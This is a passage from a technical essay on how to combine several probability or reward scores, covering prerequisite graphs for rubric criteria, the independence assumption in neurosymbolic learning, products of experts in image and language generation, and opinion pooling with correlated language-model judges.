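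The GEAR method first gives a language model the prompt and its list of criteria, and the model draws an arrow from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, lists had an average of 11.5 criteria and 10.9 arrows. Human annotators judged about 92% of 180 sampled arrows from three benchmarks to be valid. Prerequisites therefore seem to be common in detailed rubrics, although this evidence comes from the wording of the criteria and not from how verdicts vary.

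A judge then gives each criterion i a probability pᵢ. GEAR works along the arrows and replaces pᵢ with an adjusted probability qᵢ:

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) · λⱼᵢ], with one factor for each prerequisite j

Here λⱼᵢ is the fraction of the probability that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies.

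Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of having its facts right and scores 0.9 for its use of evidence. If correct facts are a strong prerequisite, the adjusted probability for evidence is

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.396

With a weak prerequisite it would be 0.648. The formula is exact when a criterion has one prerequisite, and approximate when it has several that depend on each other.

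The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities. With equal weights, the answer above scores 0.35, down from 0.60 without the adjustment. GEAR calculates an expected number of points, not the chance that every criterion holds. Expected points can be added however strongly the criteria depend on each other, so GEAR doesn't need to assume independence at this step. But a high probability on one criterion can still make up for a low probability on another if the two are unconnected.

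GEAR's model implies a joint probability, though the paper does not need to calculate it. If all the criteria describe desirable behaviour, this is the product of the *unadjusted* probabilities, here 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, because when every criterion holds, every prerequisite holds too and no discount applies. This is the general rule for two events, with 0.9 as the chance that the evidence is well used given that the facts are right. Multiplying the adjusted probabilities would give 0.12, because it would count the doubt about the facts twice.

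The log-sum rule can handle prerequisites without a graph, provided that each score is the probability of meeting a criterion *if its prerequisites are met*. For example, a developer could ask the judge to rate the use of evidence assuming that the facts are right. If the judge instead lowers the evidence score because the facts are doubtful, adding the logarithms counts that doubt twice.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with different rules and tested them on medical conversations, writing tasks and legal cases. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks. Hard gating uses the same graph as GEAR but gives no credit for a criterion if the judge considers its prerequisite unmet.

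| Rule used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Flat sum, with prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The benefit of a graph depends on having the right arrows. With Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench, GEAR scored 62.9 and the flat sum 56.7, while a random graph with the same number of arrows as GEAR's scored 55.8. Hard gating did worse than using no graph, probably because a single mistaken verdict on a prerequisite cancels credit that the answer deserved. An overconfident verdict near zero has a similar effect under the log-sum rule.

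Writing the prerequisites into the criteria, without changing the sum, gave about half of GEAR's improvement. Much of the problem with flat sums may therefore come from criteria that don't state their conditions.

### The dispute in neurosymbolic learning

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which recognises things in an input, with logical rules about those things. Many assume that the network's probabilities for different things are independent given the input, because this greatly reduces the computation the logic requires. Researchers disagree about whether the assumption itself does harm.

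*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that models that treat variables as independent are generally biased towards certainty. One example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. A model with independent probabilities for the lamps obeys this rule with probability 1 − p(red) · p(green), which reaches 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 0. Training on the rule alone therefore pushes the model towards certainty that one particular lamp is off, although the rule gives no reason to pick that lamp. The model also can't express the reasonable belief that exactly one lamp is on and that either is equally likely.

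In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) attribute the bias to the training rather than to the independence assumption. They used images of handwritten digits to represent lamps, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained on pairs that broke the rule as well as pairs that obeyed it. The independent model learned to recognise both lamps almost perfectly. A model with a separate output for each of the four combinations, which could represent any dependence, predicted the same permitted combination for every permitted input. When they removed the rule-breaking pairs, the independent model did develop the bias that van Krieken and colleagues had described.

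In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply that this task is unusually informative, because if a pair breaks the rule, both lamps must be on. They trained models to predict only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, were different. A model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the answers right. All 20 of their independent models solved the task, but 11 had swapped the digits. Since the task doesn't show which reading is correct, a model given two different digits should assign (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. An independent model that is equally unsure assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations, so it can no longer tell that the digits differ. More flexible models could represent the uncertainty, but only with a suitable architecture and training objective.

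Both sides seem to be right about their own examples. The traffic-light bias did come from one-sided training, but no training can make two independent probabilities express "one or the other". Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires add that logical rules can build dependent concepts out of independent parts. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but reply that a model with such extra parts goes beyond the independence assumption. A more recent review, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), calls independence a modelling choice whose limits apply only to systems that make it. The log-sum rule assumes independence, so those limits apply to it.

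The bias towards arbitrary certainty shouldn't affect training on the log-sum rule. "Acceptable on every property" is a pure AND, and van Krieken and colleagues prove that rules of this form are the exception to the bias. Such a rule can be satisfied in only one way, with every property holding, so the model has no alternatives to choose between arbitrarily.

The bias could return if a developer trained separate scores on overall verdicts alone. "Not acceptable on every property" has the same form as "not both lamps on", so a system trained only on rejected outputs could attribute every rejection to low helpfulness. Adding accepted outputs would help, but perhaps less than in the traffic-light experiment, because models for helpfulness and harmlessness take the same text as input, while each network in that experiment received only its own lamp. Separate labels for each property, like those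 in Anthropic's comparison data, avoid the problem.

Separate judgements of each property also cannot express uncertainty that the properties share. Van Krieken and colleagues note that independence fails when the input leaves part of the situation hidden. Suppose an answer rests on a quotation that has an even chance of being invented. If the quotation is real, the answer has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable on accuracy and the same chance on honesty. If it is invented, both chances are 0.2. Each property then has an overall probability of 0.55, and multiplying the two gives 0.30. But if accuracy and honesty are independent once the quotation's status is known, the true joint probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.04, or 0.425.

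A mixture of models that each treat the properties as independent gives the right answer here. One model covers the case where the quotation is real, and the other covers the case where it is invented. The developer multiplies the probabilities within each model, averages the two products, and then takes the logarithm. The same procedure works for groups of judges with different tastes. Each model must score every property under a single assumption, because averaging the accuracy scores and the honesty scores separately would give 0.30 again.

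## Multiplying distributions over outputs: products of experts

The probabilities multiplied so far are the chances that judges accept a given output. Machine learning also has a method that multiplies whole distributions over outputs. Hinton (1999) named this method in *Products of Experts* and proposed a way to train models that use it.

### Experts that rule outputs out

An expert here is a model that assigns a probability to every possible output, such as every sentence or every image of a given size. To combine n experts, multiply their probabilities for each output and rescale:

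p(y) = f₁(y) × f₂(y) × … × fₙ(y) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of the products over all possible outputs. For sentences or images, that sum has too many terms to compute. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities is still easy to compute, because Z cancels.

Hinton suggests that in a model of sentences, one expert could ensure that the tenses agree and another that subjects and verbs agree in number. Neither expert has to enforce the other's rule, because a sentence that breaks either rule gets a low probability from the expert for that rule. The product behaves like an "and" in that a sentence has zero probability if any expert assigns it zero.

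The usual alternative is a mixture, a weighted average of the distributions. A mixture behaves more like an "or", since one model that favours an output is enough to give it a fair probability. Suppose there are only four sentences, one for each combination of right or wrong tenses and right or wrong number. The tense expert gives 0.45 to each sentence with the right tenses and 0.05 to each of the others, and the number expert does the same for number. An equal mixture gives the fully correct sentence a probability of 0.45, the same as each expert alone, while the normalized product gives it 0.81.

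The difference between mixtures and products grows with the number of things to get right. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, estimates that it takes about 35 numbers to specify the shape, pose, expression and lighting of a face. Every model in a mixture has to cover all 35 broadly, and averaging the models can't give a sharper distribution than they have individually, whereas each expert in a product can constrain just a few of the numbers tightly.

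### The tuned policy is a product, but so is its rival

At its ideal result, training on the log-sum rule produces the policy

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p₁(y)^(1/γ) × … × pₙ(y)^(1/γ)

This is a product of n + 1 experts, namely the base policy and the n probabilities of being acceptable. The pᵢ don't sum to 1 over outputs, but Hinton notes that an expert's values need only be positive.

Because of that freedom, a product of experts need not be a conjunction. Training on the plain sum of log-odds also gives a product, with each pᵢ replaced by the odds pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). This product ranked the curt refusal above the balanced output in the earlier example, because the refusal's factor for harmlessness was 999 and the balanced output's was 9. We can read a product as the chance that an output is good in every respect only if each factor is the probability of an event and the events are independent for a given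 output.

Dividing each factor by its largest value puts it between 0 and 1, so the product can be read as the chance of passing every filter in a set, but no judge applies those filters. If the refusal's 999 is the largest harmlessness factor, the refusal always passes the harmlessness filter and the balanced output passes it 0.9% of the time.

The two kinds of product also suggest different sampling procedures. For a general product, Hinton describes having each expert generate an output independently, and repeating this until they all produce the same one. The log-sum rule at γ = 1 needs only one generator, whose output several judges must approve.

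### Counting the base policy once

This matters when a developer has tuned one policy for each property and wants to combine them without further training. At γ = 1, each tuned policy is proportional to π₀ × pᵢ. Multiplying n of them gives π₀ⁿ × p₁ × … × pₙ, which counts the base policy n times. Dividing by π₀ⁿ⁻¹ gives the policy that the log-sum rule would have produced.

Suppose the base policy produces outputs a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 on the first property and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on the second. The last column gives the share of each policy's outputs that would be acceptable on both properties, if the two verdicts on any given output are independent.

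| Policy | a | b | c | Acceptable on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Tuned for the first property | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Tuned for the second property | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Product of the two | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Product divided by the base | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The undivided product makes output *a* the most likely, although judges reject *a* on the second property four times out of five. The product succeeds no more often than the mixture, and less often than the policy tuned for the second property alone. Under the base policy, *a* is 2.5 times as likely as *c*, and the undivided product includes this factor twice. With five tuned policies, it would include the factor five times, making the ratio of *a*'s probability to *c*'s 39 times too high.

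Hinton's different remedy for experts trained separately is to raise each distribution to a fractional power before multiplying. With n policies and a power of 1/n, the base policy counts once. But each pᵢ is also raised to the power 1/n, as if the KL penalty were n times as strong. In the example this gives 0.39, 0.28 and 0.33, so a is still the most probable output. The developer can compensate by first tuning each policy with a penalty of γ/n. Two policies tuned at γ = 0.5 are proportional to π₀p₁² and π₀p₂², and the square root of their product is π₀p₁p₂, as required.

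### The same double counting in image generators

Researchers met this problem when they tried to combine concepts in image generation. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) trained separate models for the position and the colour of an object in simulated scenes. Each model assigns an image an energy, which is minus its log-probability up to a constant, so adding energies multiplies probabilities. With the position model alone, the object was in the right place in 98% of images but had the right colour in only 20%. With the colour model, the colour was almost always right, but the position was right in only 13%. With both models combined, the position was right in 80% of images and the colour in 81%. The paper doesn't give the rate for both at once, which by the Fréchet bounds must lie between 61% and 80%.

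Their formula for "position and colour" multiplies p(image given position) by p(image given colour). By Bayes' rule, each of these contains the general distribution of images, so the product counts it twice. Double counting does little harm if the training images cover all positions and colours evenly, but it favours whatever is common in them. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) repeats the formula, then derives the conjunction from conditional independence in a form that counts the general distribution only once. The two versions agree only if all images are equally probable to begin with.

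In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) divide out the repeated base when they combine several object positions. They also build more complex requests, such as a horse AND (a sandy beach OR grass plains) AND NOT a sunny day. They multiply distributions for AND, average them for OR, and for NOT divide by the "sunny" distribution raised to a power.

The NOT is an example of a factor that isn't a probability. Suppose one image has a 0.01 chance of counting as sunny and another has a 0.1 chance. Their chances of *not* being sunny are 0.99 and 0.90, so a true NOT would favour the first by a factor of 1.1. Dividing by the chance of "sunny" favours it by a factor of 10, or about 3 if that chance is first raised to the power of one half, as in the paper's experiments. Such a factor pushes towards the least sunny image possible, even among images that nobody would call sunny.

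### Sampling from the product

Even a correctly defined product can be hard to sample from. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. At each noise level, it estimates the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. In 2022, Liu and colleagues combined two models by adding the models' estimated directions and otherwise sampling as usual.

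Du and colleagues explain that this goes wrong because adding noise to a product of distributions gives a different result from multiplying their noisy versions. Sampling usually needs the direction for the noisy product, but adding the two directions gives the direction for the product of the two noisy versions. For example, two identical bell curves with variance 1 have a product with variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises it to 1.5. If the noise is added first, each curve has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* (2024) also finds that the simple sum fails even for bell curves.

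The remedy in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes many small random moves at each noise level so that the image approximately follows the product distribution for that level before the noise is reduced further. In a test on points in a plane, one model covered a ring of eight clusters and the other covered a patch containing two of them. The generated points had an average log-likelihood under the true product of −6.5 with the usual sampler and 2.4 with MCMC, using the same two models. With a model that had more noise levels, so that the usual sampler took as much computation as MCMC, the average was only −2.9. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) repeated the test and improved the results further by adding a step that accepts or rejects each move.

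The evidence from images is less clear. Du and colleagues asked for scenes with objects at one to five given positions and counted the scenes with every object in place. For one version of their model, the best MCMC sampler raised the success rate from 51% to 73% with five positions. But it also raised the rate from 71% to 92% with one position, where there are no distributions to multiply together, so most of the gain seems to come from better sampling in general. MCMC can also take five times as long.

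A sampler can fail even when there is only one property. Image generators often use "guidance", which multiplies the general distribution by p(label given image) raised to a power. A policy tuned on one log-probability has the same form. When Du and colleagues guided a model towards particular kinds of object, a classifier recognised the right kind in 19% of images from the usual sampler and in up to 95% of those from MCMC.

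*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) applies the accept-or-reject step to the whole path from noise to image. In the long run, this gives exactly the right distribution, no matter how inaccurate the learned directions are. Because Z cancels when the step compares two candidates, the method could suit products, although the paper is not about them.

### Combining language models word by word

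Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the obvious way to combine two of them is to multiply their next-token probabilities, rescale, pick a token and repeat. This method has much the same flaw.

Suppose two policies answer a question about cleaning products. Each begins with "Yes" half the time and "First" half the time, and each continuation is a single token. After "Yes", one policy gives a full recipe with probability 0.99 and a vague warning with probability 0.01, and the other does the reverse. After "First", both always give the same safe instructions.

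| Way of multiplying | "Yes" + recipe | "Yes" + warning | "First" + instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole outputs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Token by token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The product over whole outputs almost always gives the answer to which both policies assign high probability. Multiplying token by token starts with "Yes" half the time, because the policies agree about the first token and the method doesn't account for their later disagreement. Once "Yes" has been chosen, the products for the two possible second tokens are both very small, and rescaling makes them equally likely. Dividing by the base policy's probability for each token would correct the double counting, but the first token would still be chosen without accounting for the later disagreement.

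Products of earlier language models were also hard to sample from. Hinton describes a product of hidden Markov models, simple models that generate a sentence by moving between hidden states. One expert might only raise the probability of sentences in which "up" follows "shut", perhaps many words later. To generate text from the product, he resamples whole sentences repeatedly rather than generating each sentence once from left to right. A mixture is much easier to sample because one can pick a model at random and use it to generate the whole output.

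Best-of-k selection with the log-sum rule avoids the problem because the reward models score finished outputs, but it can only choose among the k outputs sampled from the base policy.

### MIRO and the ratio of all good to all bad

Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *MIRO*, apply these ideas to several reward scores at once. They labelled 16 million images with seven scores, for qualities such as beauty, appeal to users and fit with the caption, and sorted each score into bins. They then trained an image generator that takes the bins as part of its input. To get a good image, a user asks for the top bin on all seven scores. The sampler steers towards images typical of that request and away from images typical of the bottom bin on all seven. The paper shows that the ideal result, for a given caption, is

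p(y) ∝ p(y given all top) × [P(all top given y) / P(all bottom given y)]^ω

where ω is the strength of the steering. By Bayes' rule, the first factor is the general distribution of images times P(all top given y), which is the log-sum rule's target at γ = 1. It doesn't require independence, because the generator learns from images labelled with all seven scores together.

The problem is the second factor, whose logarithm is a sum of one log-ratio per score if the scores are independent for a given image. A sum doesn't guarantee that images that do well on every score are favored over images that do extremely well on one and poorly on others. Dufour and colleagues claim that it does, and that the former are "exponentially favored" because the sum covers all the scores. With only two bins per score, each ratio is the odds of the top bin, so the sum is the plain sum of log-odds. The three outputs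 from the earlier example illustrate this case.

| Output | P(both top) | P(both bottom) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |
| Lopsided | 0.4455 | 0.0055 | 81 |
| Curt refusal | 0.0999 | 0.0009 | 111 |

The ratio ranks the outputs as the plain sum did, but the first factor of the formula partly corrects this. That factor keeps the balanced output ahead of the lopsided one by 1.8 to 1 at every ω. The balanced output's lead over the refusal starts at 8 to 1 but shrinks as ω grows, and the refusal overtakes it at about ω = 6.6. This could happen in practice, since the paper's models did best at steering strengths of about 5 to 7. Adding more bins doesn't remove the problem, because a ratio can still grow without limit as the chance of the bottom bin approaches zero.

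Steering away from outputs that are at the bottom on everything hardly penalizes an output that is excellent in one respect and terrible in another, because such an output is very unlikely to be at the bottom on both. Steering away from the generator's ordinary images, made with no scores requested, would avoid this problem. The ratio p(y given all top) / p(y) is proportional to P(all top given y), so the result would be the general distribution times P(all top given y)^(1 + ω). This is the log-sum rule's target with γ = 1/(1 + ω), and it needs no independence assumption either.

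The independence assumption is also odd in this setting. The scores are calculated from the image and a caption, so for a finished image they are fixed and therefore trivially independent. They are uncertain only while the image is still noisy, and then all seven depend on how the image will turn out.

Dufour and colleagues accept that scores are often correlated but argue that, under a particular model of the dependence, the effect cancels from the ratio if the top and bottom bins are equally extreme. Their bins are about equally extreme across the whole data set, but the effect cancels only if they are equally extreme for the particular image. Suppose there are two scores, each with two bins. If each score has a 0.5 chance of being in the top bin, the ratio is 1 whatever the correlation. If each has a 0.9 chance, a correlation of 0.3 raises P(both top) from 0.81 to 0.837 and P(both bottom)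 from 0.01 to 0.037, so the ratio falls from 81 to 23.

In the experiments, training on all seven scores produced more balanced images than training on beauty alone. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt, the seven-score model got 57 out of 100 and the beauty-only model got 33. But requesting the top bin for every score didn't give the best results. In a version trained partly on more detailed captions, lowering only the requested beauty, from 1 to 0.625, raised the GenEval result from 68 to 75. Leaving beauty out of training raised the original seven-score model's result from 57 to 63.

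The ratio may be what lets beauty make up for wrong content, but a true AND could have the same problem if the most beautiful images in the training data tend to match their captions less well. The experiments can't separate these two explanations. They vary which scores the model uses and how high a user sets them, but they don't compare this ratio with steering by P(all top given y) alone.

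## Several judges of one claim, and separate judges of several claims

Adding log-odds is the right way to combine independent evidence about a single claim, but it can hide a weakness when the scores concern different properties. Suppose two doctors each calculate a dose, without conferring, and each is 90% sure of the result. If they had the same patient and got the same dose, they are judging a single claim, and that dose is more than 90% likely to be right. If they had different patients, they are judging two claims, and the chance that both doses are right is below 90%.

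### Three rules for one claim

In statistics and philosophy, opinion pooling means combining several judges' probabilities for the same claim. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three rules for doing this, given below for n judges who assign a claim the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Geometric pooling multiplies powers of the probabilities and rescales:

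T / (T + F), where T = p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ and F = (1 − p₁)^w₁ × … × (1 − pₙ)^wₙ

The weights in both rules add up to 1, and are 1/n each if all judges count equally. In its simplest form, multiplicative pooling uses the geometric formula with every weight set to 1. Geometric pooling averages the judges' log-odds, and multiplicative pooling adds them.

The table applies the rules to the balanced output, the lopsided output and the curt refusal. The three pooling columns treat each pair of numbers as two opinions about one claim, while the last column treats the pair as the probabilities of two independent claims.

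| Probabilities | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Product for two claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.81 |
| 0.45, 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.4455 |
| 0.1, 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.991 | 0.0999 |

Geometric and multiplicative pooling rank the rows in the same order as the plain sum, with the refusal first. That is reasonable if the numbers are opinions about one claim, since a judge who is 99.9% sure has presumably seen something decisive. Linear pooling happens to rank the rows in the same order as the product, but it gives the refusal 0.55, far above 0.1, the highest possible probability that both claims are true. A linear average of the probabilities of two claims is the expected share of them that are true.

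### What the plain sum of scores measures

Suppose a claim starts with odds O₀, and each judge then sees different evidence. By Bayes' rule, a judge's new odds Oᵢ are O₀ multiplied by the strength of that judge's evidence, meaning how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. So the strength is Oᵢ/O₀. If the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the claim is true and when it is false, their strengths multiply:

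pooled odds = O₀ × (O₁/O₀) × (O₂/O₀) × … × (Oₙ/O₀)

With an even prior, O₀ is 1 and this is multiplicative pooling.

Since centred reward scores are log-odds, their plain sum is the log-odds of a *single* claim if each reward model gives independent evidence about that claim and its prior odds are even. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that this kind of pooling is equivalent to a product of experts. In that product, the experts' distributions are over the possible answers to one question, such as true and false, not over all the outputs a model could write.

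The sum would suit a developer who has two reward models with separate evidence about one matter, such as whether a proof is correct. Since training needs a log-probability, the developer should add the centred scores s₁ and s₂ first and then apply the log-sigmoid once:

- two judges of one property: u = log σ(s₁ + s₂)
- one judge for each of two properties: u = log σ(s₁) + log σ(s₂)

For the lopsided output's scores, the first formula gives −0.01 and the second −0.81.

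The starting odds can matter a great deal. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes three friends in Southern California who want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. They all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If each of them says 0.8, none has learned anything about Saturday, and the pooled probability should stay at 0.8. Adding their log-odds would give 0.985, because the sum counts the local climate three times. Suppose a base policy's outputs beat a demanding reference 30% of the time. If two reward models each give an output 0.3, their scores are no evidence that it is better or worse than average, but adding their log-odds lowers the probability to 0.16.

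In *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) associate multiplicative rules with a logical AND and linear pooling with OR, but their AND differs from the one in the log-sum rule. In their setting, a geologist uses data from nearby wells and a seismic survey to work out the type of rock at some location. The AND joins these two pieces of evidence about one claim, whereas in the log-sum rule it joins separate claims.

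### How new evidence should affect the pool

One way to choose between the three rules is to compare how they handle new evidence. Suppose one judge gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9. New evidence then appears that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The group could update on it after pooling, both judges could update on it before pooling, or only the judge at 0.5 could update on it before pooling.

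| Rule | Group learns after pooling | Both judges learn before | One judge learns before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.903 | 0.886 | 0.850 |
| Geometric | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.857 |
| Multiplicative | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.973 |

If the judges share all their information, updating on new evidence before pooling should give the same result as updating after pooling. This requirement, called external Bayesianity, is why the first two geometric entries agree. Allard and colleagues report that Genest and Zidek showed, in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), that a rule that meets this requirement and some structural conditions must be geometric, with weights that add up to 1.

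If each judge has private information, it makes sense to require instead that the pooled probability be the same whether one judge learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules meet this requirement. But when both judges have used the same evidence, multiplicative pooling counts it twice, which is how it reaches 0.993.

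Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, also derived a multiplicative rule from axioms. Allard and colleagues give a version that adds a weight to each judge:

pooled odds = O₀ × (O₁/O₀)^w₁ × … × (Oₙ/O₀)^wₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the formula for independent evidence. If the weights add up to 1, O₀ cancels and the result is geometric pooling. Choosing between geometric and multiplicative pooling therefore means choosing how much separate evidence to credit the judges with, and values in between are possible.

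Linear pooling meets neither requirement. The case for it rests on two other conditions, which Dietrich and List trace to work from the early 1980s. One is that the pooled probability of a claim should depend only on the judges' probabilities for that claim. The other is that if the judges agree on every probability, the pooled probabilities should match theirs. Only linear rules satisfy both when there are more than two possible states of the world. Such a rule is easy to apply, and nobody can manipulate the result for one claim by adding other claims to the agenda. Dietrich and List consider this a reason to call linear pooling fair, but not to expect it to be accurate. In simulations of two geological models, Allard and colleagues found that weighted multiplicative pooling predicted best and linear pooling worst.

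*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that geometric pooling also works better than linear averaging when a judge's probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose one judge gives "acceptable" 0.8 and "not acceptable" 0.4, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The linear averages are 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1. Geometric pooling rescales its results to add up to 1, giving 0.63 and 0.37.

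### Is agreement evidence?

Multiplicative pooling can make a group more confident than any of its members. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and defend it with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at the same dosage with 96% confidence. Any average of the two would lower the first doctor's confidence, which seems wrong. Multiplicative pooling raises it to over 99.8%.

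Some philosophers object that if everyone already gives a claim the same probability, pooling should leave that probability unchanged. Easwaran and colleagues reply that we could then never treat a colleague's agreement as evidence. Dietrich and List's distinction between shared and separate information seems to settle this. If two judges have read the same file and both say 0.6, the file supports 0.6. If they have read different files, both files favour the claim, and 0.69 is reasonable.

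A stronger objection concerns claims about chance. Easwaran and colleagues describe a coin that is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time. Two people each give heads a probability of 0.6. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.69, yet both people know that the chance of heads can't be above 0.67. Easwaran and colleagues solve this by pooling the two people's opinions about which coin it is. Since each gives heads a probability of 0.6, each must think the coin is biased with probability 0.6. Pooling raises this to 0.69, which makes the probability of heads about 0.62. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, also find that multiplicative pooling is especially suited to hypotheses about chances. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that pooling opinions about such hypotheses effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

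This objection applies to many reward scores. A preference probability is often an estimate of the share of judges who would prefer an output. If two reward models both estimate that share at 90%, their agreement is a reason to trust the estimate, but not to raise it to 98.8%, as adding their log-odds would do. Averaging is better in this case. Adding log-odds makes more sense when the question is factual, such as whether a calculation is correct, and each score expresses uncertainty about the answer.

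The assumption of independent evidence also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Easwaran and colleagues point out that if each juror is 80% reliable, ten jurors who all vote the same way provide exactly as much support as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. This is correct for independent jurors, but people may resist it because they sensibly doubt that 2,010 people's errors would be independent.

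### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Combining Expert Judgments*, a paper from the 1970s, showed that a decision maker should multiply their own probabilities by those of a well-calibrated expert and rescale the result. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that such a rule gives the decision maker no way to allow for dependence between the two opinions. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, calls high correlation between experts typical and shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same number of independent experts or fewer.

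Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that number for language models. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes:

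9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The models were unanimous on 319 pairs. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time (odds of about 10,000 to 1), but they were right only 90.9% of the time (about 10 to 1). The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%.

Some pairs are harder than others, which makes the judges' errors coincide. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. Human disagreement may be a poor guide to which pairs are hard for language models. But the reason errors coincide matters little for multiplicative pooling, which requires the judges to be independent given only the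 correct answer, because shared difficulty and shared training data both break that condition.

The result was similar when the models chose the better of two chatbot responses, a task closer to reward modelling. The effective number of votes was 1.99, and the panel's accuracy of 92.7% was below the best single model's 95.5%. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors, since the two models in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. The panel included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so results could differ for newer models.

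Easwaran and colleagues suggest using weights to account for dependence between judges. If five judges provide as much evidence as three independent ones, each gets a weight of 3/5. For Kohli's panel, the weight would be 2.18/9, or 0.24. The next table compares the two versions of multiplicative pooling when nine judges all give the same probability to a claim that started at even odds.

| Each judge's probability | Pooled as nine independent judges | Pooled as 2.18 judges |
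|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.975 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.9995 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.999999997 | 0.992 |

Without the weights, slight leanings among the judges produce a combined score that is nearly certain. Outputs that the judges score at 0.6 and 0.7 become almost indistinguishable, while outputs scored slightly below 0.5 seem almost certain to fail. This distorts results most when a developer then adds logarithms across properties. If all nine judges give an output 0.1 on one property, that property's term in the log-sum rule is −19.8 without the weights and −4.8 with them.

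The sampling formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so using it to set the weights is only a rule of thumb. It roughly fits Kohli's unanimous verdicts. Suppose each model is right 68% of the time, close to the panel's average, and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers. If the three answers are equally common, an answer with 2.18 independent votes would be right about 92% of the time, near the observed 90.9%.

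Kohli tried more elaborate ways of counting the votes, including estimating each model's error pattern and weighting models by accuracy, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weighting can keep a developer from overstating the panel's confidence, but it can't add the evidence that independent votes would have provided. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation would raise the effective number of votes to about 3.5.

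### Pooling first or multiplying first

Often, several judges each rate several properties, so a developer has to both pool the judges' ratings and multiply across properties. The order of these steps can change the answer. Suppose each judge regards helpfulness and harmlessness as independent. Half the judges give an output 0.95 on both properties, and the other half give it 0.45 on both.

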